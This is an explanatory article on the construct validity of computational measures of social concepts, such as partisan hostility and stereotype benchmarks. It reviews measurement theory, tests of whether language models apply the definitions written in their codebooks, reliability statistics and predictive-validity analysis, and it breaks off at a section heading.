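# Construct validity of computational measures of social concepts

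## Constructs, measures and what it means for a measure to be valid

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support interpreting a set of scores as measurements of an abstract property, such as hostility, political ideology or socioeconomic status. The term originated in psychological testing in the 1950s. It has recently spread to computer science because software now produces many such scores. American school districts rate teachers with statistical models of their students' test results, US courts use software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, and social scientists use language models to score speeches and social-media posts for bias or creativity.

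Social scientists call properties like these, which nobody can observe directly, *constructs*. People have to infer a construct from *indicators*, which are observable quantities that serve as signs of it. *Operationalisation* is the step from a defined construct to a procedure that yields numbers. That procedure is the *instrument*, which may be a word list, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories), a coding guide for human readers or a language model with a written prompt. A *measurement model* is the set of stated assumptions, often equations, that link the construct to its indicators and their errors.

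Suppose a team wants to study hostility between supporters of rival parties, and has a language model rate how hostile each social-media post is towards supporters of another party. Partisan hostility is the construct, the wording of the post supplies the indicators, and the model with its prompt is the instrument. The resulting rating is called a hostility score, and it is valid if it actually measures partisan hostility.

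### Height and socioeconomic status

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, start from a property that hardly seems to need any of this, a person's height. Suppose someone measures the same person N times with a ruler. Each reading ĥₙ is the true height h plus an error εₙ:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

The angle of the ruler, the spacing of its marks and human carelessness all contribute to the error in each reading. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a small variance σ², they cancel out as N grows, and the average of the N readings converges on the true value h.

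Even height has to be defined before it can be measured. Hair and shoes usually don't count, though they might to someone designing a doorway, and for someone who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may be the relevant measure. Errors in measuring height can also be systematic. Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Toma and colleagues in which both men and women overstated their height on dating websites, men more often and by more. If a group overstates its height by b on average, the average of its reports converges on the true average plus b, so collecting more reports does not remove the error. Because b is larger for men than for women, the reports also exaggerate the difference in average height between men and women.

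Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, cannot be measured directly. The simplest way to quantify it is to use income as a proxy. This requires two assumptions, whether or not they are written down. The first is a measurement model that links status s to income i, in the simplest case s = i. The second is a measurement error model that links true income i to recorded income î, in the simplest case î = i. Together they give s = î, which treats the income in a payroll record as the person's status.

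Income (i) could also be linked to status (s) in other ways. If i = 4s², someone with four times another person's income has twice the status, whereas if s = i, they have four times the status. If i ~ N(s, σ²), income scatters randomly around status, so two people of equal status can earn quite different amounts. We can't tell which of these is right from a list of incomes, because the list doesn't include status.

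Either assumption can fail without the other. Human Rights Watch found a failure of the error model in Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window starting from the date of the claim. A worker who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. The link between income and status fails for an artist with a large fortune and a small income, whose status is higher than the income suggests. A better window would fix the benefits calculation, but it would not make income a better measure of the artist's status, because the artist's income is already recorded correctly.

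### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same score when the construct has not changed, and valid to the extent that it measures the right construct. In *How to Analyze Political Attention with Minimal Assumptions and Costs*, Quinn, Monroe and colleagues (2010) used a statistical model to sort more than 118,000 US Senate speeches by topic. Jacobs and Wallach quote that paper's question for reliability, "can it be repeated?", and its question for validity, "is it right?"

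In the height example, reliability roughly means that σ² is small, and validity roughly means that b is zero. A tape measure with its first inch cut off is reliable but not valid, because it gives the same wrong height every morning. If an adult's readings differ by several inches from one day to the next, the instrument looks unreliable, but the cause may be a decision about the construct, such as counting shoes as part of height. Occasionally readings differ because the person's height has changed, since adults get shorter as they age.

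Methodologists disagree about whether an unreliable measure can be valid. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes two positions. Some writers consider only systematic error when judging validity, so scores with a lot of random error may still be valid because they are right on average. Others require a valid measure to be free of both kinds of error, which makes reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity. Adcock and Collier don't choose between the two positions and focus on systematic error. How much the disagreement matters depends on what the scores are used for. In the invented example, a noisy hostility score might rank two large groups of users correctly but be useless for deciding whether to remove a particular post.

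The comparison with statistical bias also has a limit. Height has a true value, h, and a sceptic can check a measurement of it with a better ruler. No such check exists for status or hostility, so the case for validity has to rest on indirect evidence.

### Seven aspects of construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach sort that evidence into seven aspects. The right-hand column below applies each aspect to income as a measure of socioeconomic status. All entries but the last follow Jacobs and Wallach's discussion.

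| Aspect | Question | Income as a measure of status |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | A chief executive scores above a barista, as most people would expect. |
| Content validity | Does the measure take in what belongs to the construct, and only that? | It leaves out wealth, education and occupation. |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other, already validated measurements of the same construct? | It should agree in part with a broader index that also counts wealth, education and family size. |
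| Discriminant validity | Do the scores stay apart from measurements of other constructs, beyond the true relation between them? | In the United States, a perfect correlation with gender or none at all with race would be a warning. |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict outside quantities related to the construct but not used in building the measure? | It should help to predict what people buy. |
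| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores bear out hypotheses about the construct that already have good support? | People with lower scores should tend to have worse health. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores, and is that acceptable? | An agency that gives aid to everyone on low pay would also give it to the wealthy artist. |

Content validity covers more than the table shows. It includes whether people agree on what the construct is, whether the measure uses the right observable properties, and whether it combines them in a way that matches how they relate to the construct.

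Jacobs and Wallach regard predictive and hypothesis validity as mainly about how useful the scores are, whereas the four aspects above them in the table concern what the scores mean. The distinction is not sharp, because a failure of usefulness often reveals a problem with meaning. For example, low-income people tend to have worse health, but students from wealthy families often have low incomes and good health care, and they are young. Anyone who looks into why these students are exceptions will find wealth and education, which income leaves out.

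No single row settles the matter, and the answers come in degrees.

### From separate validities to one judgement

In intelligence testing, psychologists had commonly defined validity as the correlation between a test and some outside criterion. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what publishers should investigate before releasing a test, and distinguished four types of validity. *Predictive* validity was the correlation with a criterion obtained later, and *concurrent* validity the correlation with one obtained at about the same time. *Content* validity meant that the test items fairly sampled the material of interest. The committee's new term, *construct* validity, applied when no available criterion or body of material fully defined the quality being tested.

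Cronbach and Meehl, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), explained construct validity with an imaginary test X. Suppose its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The coefficient and the conditions of the study are enough to report how well X predicts sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is open to challenge because X might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which counts against ambition. Given these results, Cronbach and Meehl would be substantially confident that X measures proneness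 to anxiety, provided that the current theory of anxiety can explain the correlations found and does not predict any that were absent.

The weak point of this reasoning is that every piece of evidence is imperfect. The fraternity brothers, for example, may be poor judges of tenseness. Cronbach and Meehl answer with the history of the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch, and they took an interest in the expansion of mercury because it roughly matched what they felt. But observers agreed more closely when they read the mercury than when they relied on touch, the thermometer gave nearly constant melting points for the same material, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why the mercury rises. Touch had been the criterion for the thermometer, but it proved to be the poorer instrument. Researchers can therefore start with weak criteria for a construct and later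 replace them, provided the evidence remains consistent. That condition is hard to meet, and few social constructs are supported by a theory comparable to the kinetic theory.

In 1966 the official standards merged predictive and concurrent validity into "criterion-related" validity, which left three types of validity. According to Adcock and Collier, dissatisfaction grew because researchers too often treated any one of the three as enough. A test publisher, for example, could report a single good correlation and no other evidence.

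Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) set out the alternative that most measurement theorists had by then accepted. Validity is one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on scores. It concerns what the scores mean, so the same test may support an interpretation for one population but not for another. Messick names two main threats. In *construct underrepresentation*, the measure is too narrow, as income is for status. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something other than the construct affects the scores, as when a test of subject knowledge uses such difficult prose that poor readers fail it. Messick treats six aspects of validity (content, substantive, structural, generalizability, external and consequential) as parts of one argument. That argument may even omit a particular form of evidence, if there is a good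 case for doing without it and defensible convergent and discriminant evidence remains.

Adcock and Collier brought the unified view to political science, where they wanted one standard for both statistical work and case studies. They proposed keeping "validity" for the overall idea and calling the various procedures types of "validation". They judged validity against the *systematised concept*, the explicit definition a researcher chooses from the many meanings of a word like democracy. Jacobs and Wallach then drew on political science, education and psychology to assemble their seven aspects for computing, with fairness in mind. They argued that much of the harm people attribute to biased algorithms starts as a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation.

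Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same seven to the evaluation of generative AI, calling them lenses and treating each as a source of evidence. They use them to examine the definition as well as the instrument. For example, if a team's definition of text that demeans a social group omits common slurs, a colleague may notice on a first reading, before anyone has scored a text. They also hold that researchers must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

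Practice has lagged behind the theory. A language model represents each text as a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in language processing repeatedly measure how close two embeddings are, then call the result novelty, creativity or bias without enough checking. This is the same shortcut as using income to measure status. A large distance between two papers' embeddings may reflect a real break in ideas or only a change of vocabulary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some papers validate their measures far more carefully than others, but they find the pattern in a substantial and influential part of the field.

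### Differences in terminology

Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the noun "validity". Some of the resulting terms mean the same thing. Terms with more than one meaning, such as "construct validity", are more troublesome. In psychology, "construct validity" has come to mean the whole question of whether scores measure what people take them to measure. In political science, it often means one particular procedure.

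Adcock and Collier call that procedure "nomological/construct validation" and sum it up as "Assume the Hypothesis, Evaluate the Measure". The researcher takes a reasonably well-established causal hypothesis as given and checks whether the new scores confirm it again. Jacobs and Wallach's hypothesis validity is similar but broader, because the hypothesis must be substantively interesting but need not be causal.

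The meaning of "predictive validity" has also changed. The 1954 committee used the term for cases where a tester wanted to forecast the criterion for its own sake. An employer giving an aptitude test with blocks, for example, cares how well people will work, not how well they handle the blocks. In the seven-part scheme, a successful prediction counts as evidence about the construct. The same correlation can serve either purpose, but only the later usage involves a claim about what the scores mean.

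The boundary between predictive and hypothesis validity is also unsettled. Jacobs and Wallach use the example that people of higher status are more likely to appear in the *New York Times*. Researchers can treat this claim as a substantive hypothesis or merely as a convenient correlate, depending on taste, so some authors merge the two aspects. The label matters little as long as researchers state which relation they tested and why they expected to find it.

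Adcock and Collier treat criterion validation, a separate category in the older scheme, as a special case of convergent validation in which one of the measures is good enough to serve as the standard. For example, survey researchers can compare official voting records with people's answers about whether they voted, but most social constructs have no such record.

The authors disagree more sharply about face validity. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a prerequisite because scores that look absurd are unlikely to pass any other test. Adcock and Collier avoid the term because they found too many definitions of it. Cronbach and Meehl remark that the expansion of mercury has no face validity as an index of hotness. This doesn't seem to contradict Jacobs and Wallach, because Cronbach and Meehl are considering whether the indicator resembles the construct, while Jacobs and Wallach ask whether the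 resulting scores look right. A thermometer that reads higher in boiling water than in ice easily passes Jacobs and Wallach's test.

Jacobs and Wallach differ substantively from Messick on consequences. They and Wallach and colleagues credit Messick with introducing consequential validity, but he warned against treating it as a separate type. He held that harm from using a test counts against validity only when it stems from a flaw in the measurement, such as one of the two threats above. He considered harm that follows from an accurate measurement a problem for social policy. Jacobs and Wallach take a broader view, holding that nobody should use scores in a setting where doing so would compromise values that people wish to uphold, whatever the source of the problem.

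## Defining the construct, building the measure and checking that it is stable

Researchers must decide what a score should measure and build an instrument to produce it before they can test whether the score is valid. Wallach and colleagues divide this work into four levels, adapted from Adcock and Collier. The first is the *background concept*, the range of meanings people give a word such as hostility. The second is the *systematised concept*, which narrows that range to one definition. The third is the instrument, and the fourth is the scores it produces.

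### From a concept to a count

Wallach and colleagues work through the example of measuring how far a chatbot's outputs demean social groups. At the start, the concept covers every social group and every idea of what it means to demean one. A team narrows it by choosing some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The team then defines demeaning text as text that links a group with dehumanising or offensive associations, or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity.

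Two careful readers could still disagree about whether a given sentence fits. The team therefore searches social psychology, sociolinguistics and anthropology for patterns of language that mark demeaning text. It might settle on five:

- equating a group with an animal
- urging others to treat the group like animals
- equating the group with an object
- giving the group the qualities of an object
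- equating the group with a disease or disorder

Each pattern becomes an indicator, whose value is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output. If cₖ is the count for pattern k, the score for one output is

D = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅

For example, an output that compares people over 40 to dinosaurs once and calls them dead wood twice scores 3. The chatbot's total is the sum of D over all its outputs.

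The choice to sum the patterns is part of the definition. Every pattern has the same weight, so urging people to treat a group like animals counts the same as comparing the group to furniture. Longer outputs also have more room for patterns, so a wordy chatbot can get a higher total than a terse one whose sentences are just as demeaning. Correcting for length makes sense if the team wants to measure how densely demeaning text occurs, but not if it wants to measure the total amount.

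The team still has to decide who will do the counting, which is part of designing the instrument. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) cost least but may need more training. The team also has to write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, train the annotators and run pilot studies. In practice it will go back and forth between the definition and the instrument, because a pattern that is too expensive to count may have to be dropped from the definition.

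### Disputes about the definition and disputes about the instrument

People with disabilities might object that the five patterns leave out a common way of demeaning them, which is to call them "inspirational". They would be disputing the definition, so more careful annotators would not resolve the objection. An auditor might instead find a bug that drops one of the counts from the sum, which is a fault in the instrument that changing the definition would not fix.

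Anyone affected by a measure's scores can argue about a written definition, but few of them can read the code that produces the scores. Wallach and colleagues therefore want teams to finish the definition as a separate step, since otherwise only engineers can see most of the choices. Jacobs and Wallach add that disagreements about what a construct means are disagreements about values, which people should argue about openly instead of through mathematics.

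Mistaking a difference in definition for a measurement error can ruin a good measure. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, compare two projects that record protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which covers the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. If the first project counts more protests than the second, neither has necessarily miscounted. A researcher who treated the gap as an error and adjusted one measure to match the other would only be replacing one definition with another.

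### Two benchmarks without a clear definition

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are widely used sets of test sentences for checking whether language models reproduce stereotypes. Each test has a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical version of a text. The score is the percentage of tests in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical version, and an ideal model scores 50%. StereoSet usually changes the attribute ("Girls tend to be more soft/determined than boys"), while CrowS-Pairs changes the group. Crowdworkers wrote the sentences for both, and other crowdworkers checked them.

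Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, read the tests closely and found many that have little to do with stereotypes. One StereoSet test on race opens with "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon". The model must then choose between an exchange student who starred in art shows and one who starred in the football team. The opening sentence is about fish and mentions a nationality rather than a race, and it is unclear which answer would reveal a racial stereotype. A CrowS-Pairs test contrasts betting on a Scottish horse with betting on an American one.

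Four of the researchers then checked random samples of 100 tests for a list of such faults. The share of tests with none of the faults was 6% for StereoSet's single-sentence tests, 0% for its multi-sentence tests and 3% for CrowS-Pairs. Careless editing explains little of this, because ignoring typos, grammar and similar inconsistencies raises the figures only to 10%, 9% and 7%. Most tests failed because of what their writers took a stereotype to be, or because of how the paired sentences represented it.

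*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) quotes StereoSet's definition of a stereotype as "a generalized perception of a specific group of humans". This leaves much open, including whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype. One StereoSet test follows a sentence about Afghanistan with the statement that most people there are Muslim, which is true. Wallach and colleagues point out that crowdworkers had to answer such questions for themselves, and that their answers may have conflicted.

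Asking more crowdworkers didn't expose the problem. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that crowdworkers validated 80% of a sample of the benchmark's pairs, compared with 62% for StereoSet. These figures are compatible with the much lower ones from Blodgett and colleagues, because people can agree that a sentence sounds like a stereotype without agreeing on what a stereotype is.

The lack of a definition also affects the scores. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) scored a set of language models on the gender tests from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.325, which chance could explain. It rose to 0.447 after they edited or removed faulty tests. They then sorted the tests using four categories of gender stereotype from social psychology: personality traits, attitudes and beliefs, behaviour, and physical appearance.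 StereoSet dealt mostly with traits and CrowS-Pairs mostly with behaviour. When both had a similar mix of categories, the correlation reached 0.667. The models were older models and modified versions of them, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the two benchmarks had been covering different parts of gender stereotyping under the same name, and fixing individual sentences could not have corrected that mismatch.

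### Choosing an instrument

Once a team has defined the construct, it can choose among several kinds of instrument. Each rests on a different assumption about how text relates to the construct. The examples below are invented, and all measure partisan hostility.

| Instrument | How it scores a post | Main assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Counts words such as "traitor" | A word signals hostility wherever it occurs | "They called me a traitor" counts as an insult |
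| Embedding | Compares the post's list of numbers with those of known hostile posts | Closeness reflects hostility more than topic or style | A calm post about a heated debate lands near hostile ones |
| Trained classifier | Applies patterns learned from posts that people have labelled | The labels follow the definition, and new posts resemble the old ones | New insults go unnoticed |
| Prompted language model | Rates the post according to written instructions | The model applies the definition it receives | The model rates any angry post as hostile |

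*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these on news reports of political events. The task was to label what one actor did to another, using 15 categories, and it requires close attention to the rules. For example, an activist who announces a hunger strike is making a threat, one who carries it out is protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations is yielding. The researchers scored each system with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses cases of a category or applies the category to cases that don't belong in it.

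A program based on dictionaries and patterns did much worse than small language models that had definitions in their prompts. The best prompted approach averaged 0.633, but an earlier system reached 0.824 by checking each text against hand-written statements and then following a decision tree designed for this task. One plausible reason is that its designers built the distinction between announcing, doing and ending into the tree, whereas a prompted model has to infer it from the instructions.

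### Whether a language model uses the definition in its prompt

*Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) found that published studies often give the model no definition, but even a model that is given one may not apply it. Halterman and Keith tested this with a *codebook*, the document of definitions and rules that human coders follow. The codebook they used covers political violence in Pakistan and has 12 categories, some of which differ from everyday usage. For example, it classifies a fight between students and police as a "violent political demonstration" rather than a "riot", because neither side in a riot can be a state force.

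*Codebook LLMs* tested how well Mistral-7B, a small language model, labeled news reports when parts of the codebook were removed. In the published version, the full codebook gave an F1 of 0.53 and the category names alone gave 0.29. Adding only short definitions to the names lowered the F1 to 0.20, so the gain from the full codebook depended on its examples, clarifying notes and reminder about the form of the answer.

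Halterman and Keith also added an arbitrary rule, that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and inserted a remark about elephants into the reports. The label should change only when both the rule and the remark are present. The two small models in this test often got at least one of the four combinations of rule and remark wrong. In another case, Mistral-7B labelled a text a rally, apparently because the word "rally" appeared in its first sentence, although the text matched the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

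Later results are more mixed. He and colleagues found that definitions helped four small models. Average F1 rose from 0.457 with names alone to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases. But listing the same entries in reverse order changed 21.2% of the answers on a subset of 312 texts.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) paired each definition with the name of a different category. A model that followed the definitions would switch to the new names. On reports of US protests, Mistral-7B switched for 11% of texts and kept the original names for 56%. Further training on human-labelled texts improved ordinary accuracy, but mainly by strengthening the link with the original names. Agreement with those names rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, while agreement with the swapped definitions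 rose reliably in only one. The test is artificial, since no researcher would deliberately label marches as rallies, and human coders might also find it difficult. Still, it shows that a model can become more accurate without relying more on the written definition.

Larger models seem to use codebooks better. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) turned three codebooks from experimental economics into prompts for large and small versions of GPT 5.4 and Qwen 3.5. The codebooks produced 82–88% agreement with human coders. The large models benefited from more detail, while the small ones gained little and sometimes did worse. However, the study tested only texts on which two human coders had agreed, which leaves out many of the hardest cases. High agreement also cannot show whether a model is using the codebook's definition or the ordinary meaning of the category's name when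 both lead to the same answer.

A model already associates an everyday word like "hostile" with certain kinds of text, so it may score posts by those associations instead of the team's definition. The team can test this by changing the definition. If it adds a rule that insults to politicians don't count, posts with such insults should score lower and other posts should score about the same. If nothing changes, the scores reflect the model's existing associations with the word, and the team should not present them as measurements of its own definition. A larger model, better examples or a trained classifier might solve the problem, but the team would need to repeat the test with each.

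### Face and content checks

In a face check, people read posts with high, middling and low scores and judge whether the order makes sense. The check works better if they rank some posts before they see the scores, since almost any score can look reasonable once someone starts to explain it. If the readers all come from one party, they might miss insults to the other.

Content checks compare the instrument with the definition, and the definition with the background concept. Jacobs and Wallach show what such a check can uncover in the statistical models that rate teachers, known as *value-added models*. One widely used version treats a student's test result roughly as follows:

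test score = local average + effects of current and past teachers + error

The local average is for the same subject, grade and year. The model weights each teacher's effect by that teacher's share of the student's teaching time. A teacher's rating depends on these effects across all of their students.

The ratings are plausible on their face, because good teaching does tend to raise test scores, but their content has two gaps. The model leaves out anything a teacher achieves that the tests don't measure. It also has no term for what happens outside school, so a teacher's rating may suffer if several students in the class have a bad year at home. Structurally, the model assumes that the effects of successive teachers simply add up, but how much a student gains from this year's teacher may depend on what last year's teacher covered.

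Jacobs and Wallach cite a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score from the model although her principal, colleagues and students' parents all gave her excellent reviews. These reviewers had seen her teach or knew how their children were doing, and the model used none of that information. But they could have been too generous, so the conflict doesn't prove that the score was wrong.

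### Stability checks

Another teacher in O'Neil's book, Tim Clifford, had taught in New York City for more than 26 years. A value-added model gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Jacobs and Wallach consider it extremely unlikely that his teaching had changed that much.

Small classes are one possible reason for such swings. Suppose, purely for illustration, that students' results vary around their teacher's true effect with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average for a class of 25 will then typically be off by 10/√25 = 2 points. If teachers' true effects also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability of the averages is

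2² / (2² + 2²) = 0.5

so half of the variance in the scores is error. Many teachers would move noticeably from year to year, though a jump as large as Clifford's would still be rare. His case comes from a book that criticises these models, and it cannot tell us how common such jumps are. A district could find out by comparing two years of scores for all its teachers before it judged anyone by them.

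With a language model, a team can check stability much more cheaply, but it has to vary the right things. The simplest check, running the same prompt on the same posts twice, detects only randomness in the model's answers. He and colleagues had turned that randomness off, so a repeat run should have given almost identical labels, yet reversing the codebook still changed a fifth of them.

A team should therefore also reword the prompt and reorder its parts without changing their meaning. Çelebi and Penczynski found that such changes had no significant effect on the accuracy of GPT 5.4 but affected the Qwen models somewhat, in no consistent direction. It is safer to count how many individual scores change, because accuracy can stay the same if as many labels become wrong as become right.

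Researchers also need to count the texts a model does not rate. Desai and colleagues describe one study that discarded texts that triggered a content filter and another that repeated the prompt until the model produced a number. If a model refuses to rate the most hostile posts, discarding them removes the cases at the top of the scale.

A measure can also change when a company replaces the model behind it. Partly for this reason, Halterman and Keith chose models with downloadable weights, which researchers can keep and run again. A team that relies on a company's service can set aside a fixed sample of posts and score it with both the old and new versions. Without this check, the team could mistake a model switch in June for a rise in hostility.

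### Intraclass correlation and Pearson's r

Teams often summarise such comparisons with Pearson's correlation, r, but r is unaffected by some kinds of disagreement. Suppose one prompt gives five posts scores of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and a reworded prompt gives the same posts 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Here r is 1, because the second score is always 20 points higher than the first. But if a platform hides every post that scores above 55, it will hide one post using the first prompt and three using the second.

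The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) can take the shift into account. The version that measures absolute agreement is

ICC = V_posts / (V_posts + V_prompts + V_rest)

where V_posts is the variance due to differences between posts, V_prompts the variance due to some prompts giving higher scores overall, and V_rest whatever variance remains. In this example the three values are 250, 200 and 0, so the ICC is 250/450, or about 0.56. Another version, which measures consistency, leaves out V_prompts and gives 1. Consistency is enough if the team only wants to rank posts with a single prompt, but anyone who applies a fixed cut-off needs absolute agreement.

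An ICC also depends on the sample. If all the posts are mild, V_posts is small and the ICC falls, even though the instrument hasn't changed. The team should therefore calculate the ICC on posts like those it plans to study. If the instrument assigns categories instead of numbers, the team can use Fleiss's kappa, a similar measure that corrects agreement for chance.

### Setting up the hostility score

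For the invented hostility score, the team defines a post as hostile to the extent that it expresses contempt for ordinary supporters of another party, wishes them harm or denies that they are decent people. The definition excludes criticism of policies, attacks on politicians and anger at the author's own side. Someone could reasonably object that contempt for a politician often extends to the politician's voters. That would be a dispute about the definition, which is possible because the team has stated one. The team gives the definition and examples to a language model, which rates each post from 0 to 100.

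The team expects the main nuisance factors to be general negativity, profanity and topic. A post about a bereavement or a lost job may be bleak without being hostile to anyone. Profanity could also raise the score, although friends swear at each other affectionately and people can express contempt politely. Posts about immigration may contain more hostility than posts about road repairs, and a model that has learned this could score a calm post about immigration too high.

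In this invented example, the team scores the same posts with several rewordings of the prompt and obtains a reliability of 0.80, measured as an intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement. This means that 80% of the variance in scores comes from stable differences between posts, and the other 20% comes from the wording of the prompt and remaining error. A model that consistently responded only to swear words could be just as reliable.

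Before going further, the team writes down what it expects to find if the score really measures partisan hostility. Once it has seen the results, it will be able to think of a reason for almost any of them. Its invented list reads:

- Other users will report posts with high scores more often than posts with low scores.
- The scores will agree with the ratings of trained readers from both parties who use the same definition.
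- They will also agree with other validated measures of partisan hostility.
- They will agree less closely with measures of general negativity and profanity than with the readers' ratings.
- Among posts that readers consider equally hostile, the scores will not depend on topic.
- People who identify strongly with a party will write posts with higher scores, on average, than people who identify with it weakly.

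## Testing predictive validity

The first expectation on the team's list, that users will report posts with high hostility scores more often, concerns predictive validity. The *outcome* is the quantity that the scores should predict, here the rate of reports. It must not have been used to build the measure.

The outcome doesn't have to be in the future, and it can be a cause or an effect of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach give the example that taller people generally weigh more, so measurements of height should predict weight to some extent. They should also be related to the height of people's parents, which is a cause. For partisan hostility, user reports are an effect, and having just watched an attack advertisement is a possible cause of the author's hostility.

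### Accuracy on held-out data

Developers usually test a classifier on *held-out* data, labelled examples they kept back from training. High accuracy on these examples shows that the classifier can reproduce the labels on new texts. It doesn't show that the labels, or the classifier's scores, relate to anything else.

Li and colleagues built a gratitude score using GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. They tested eight versions of the score on 2,000 comments. Depending on the version, a randomly chosen comment with the gratitude label scored higher than a randomly chosen one without it 94–97% of the time. One false positive was a sarcastic "thank you" followed by an insult about the other person's ingratitude. But the label and the score are both based on the same words, so a test of predictive validity would need an outcome from outside the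 collection, such as whether the writer later returned the favour.

Few papers seem to test their measures against outside outcomes. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers that proposed text-based measures of social concepts. Only one fully met their standard for such tests. It linked a measure of how much teachers build on what students say to outcomes such as satisfaction with the teaching. Three others got partial credit for using weaker outcomes, such as the forum a post came from. The remaining 13 had no such test. The sample is small, and less prominent papers may differ.

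### Running the test

The team first chooses an outcome and writes down why it should be related to the construct, in which direction, and roughly how strongly. For user reports, it might expect a moderate positive correlation, since many people ignore hostile posts and some report posts because they disagree with them. A nearly perfect correlation would be suspicious, because it could mean that the measure was partly based on the outcome, for instance if someone had trained the model on reported posts. The team also has to check that the platform doesn't already use the score to hide posts, since nobody can report a post they never see. It should count reports per thousand views, because popular posts get more reports.

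Next, the team fits the outcome on the score alone:

Y = a + bS + error

Here Y is the rate of reports, S is the hostility score and b is how much the rate rises for each extra point of hostility. The team then adds the nuisance factors it listed earlier, such as profanity (Z₁) and general negativity (Z₂):

Y = a + bS + c₁Z₁ + c₂Z₂ + error

Now b compares posts with the same amount of profanity and negativity but different hostility scores. Li and colleagues recommend a simple linear equation like this one because it makes the score's own contribution easier to see.

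A positive b may still be too small to matter, so the team also calculates how much the score improves the prediction. R² is the share of the variance in the outcome that an equation accounts for. The gain is

ΔR² = R²(nuisance factors and score) − R²(nuisance factors only)

Both values should come from posts that the team did not use to fit the equations. On the posts used for fitting, adding a variable almost always raises R², even if the variable is just random numbers. All posts by one author should also go into the same part of the data, or the equation may predict well only because it was fitted to other posts by the same authors.

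Finally, the team repeats the analysis with a *placebo outcome*, which the construct should not predict. The best placebo is one that a suspected problem would affect in the same way as the real outcome. For example, if the team worries that accounts posting in bulk both swear a lot and attract user reports, it could use removals by a spam filter that uses only links and posting speed. Partisan hostility should not predict these removals once the team has accounted for the nuisance factors. If the score predicts them about as well as it predicts user reports, bulk accounts probably explain much of the result for reports.

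### Partial correlation in the invented example

In the invented example, the hostility score correlates at 0.45 with user reports, which fits the team's expectation. But profanity correlates at 0.55 with the score and 0.60 with reports. Perhaps the model gives high scores to posts with swear words, and users report those posts, whether or not they are hostile to anyone's party.

A *partial correlation* shows how strongly two quantities are related after taking a third into account. In effect, the team predicts both the score and the reports from profanity, then correlates what is left over. With S for the score, Y for reports and P for profanity, the formula is

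r(S,Y given P) = (r_SY − r_SP × r_PY) / √((1 − r_SP²)(1 − r_PY²))

The invented numbers give

(0.45 − 0.55 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.55²)(1 − 0.60²)) = (0.45 − 0.33) / √(0.6975 × 0.64) ≈ 0.18

The score and reports would have a correlation of 0.33 if profanity were the only thing connecting them. Profanity alone accounts for 36% of the variance in reports (R² = 0.36), and adding the score raises this to about 38%.

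How bad this is depends on how profanity relates to hostility. If most swearing has nothing to do with hostility, 0.18 is the fairer figure. But people also swear at supporters of the other party because they despise them. In that case hostility causes the swearing, which causes the reports, so controlling for profanity removes part of what the team wants to measure. The three correlations are the same in both cases, so the team can't tell from them alone which case is right.

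The team could test whether the score still predicts reports in posts without swear words. It could also ask readers to separate swearing aimed at the other party's supporters from all other swearing, and control only for the second kind. Until then, it should publish both 0.45 and 0.18.

General negativity or topic, rather than hostility, could account for the remaining 0.18. So could profanity itself, if the team has measured it badly. Suppose the team's list of swear words misses deliberate misspellings, so that only 80% of the variance in its count reflects real differences in profanity and the rest is random error. Correcting for this raises the two correlations with profanity to about 0.61 and 0.67 and lowers the partial correlation to 0.06. The 0.18 is also subject to sampling error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.36 with 100 independent posts, and from 0.14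 to 0.22 with 2,000.

### Twitter language and heart disease

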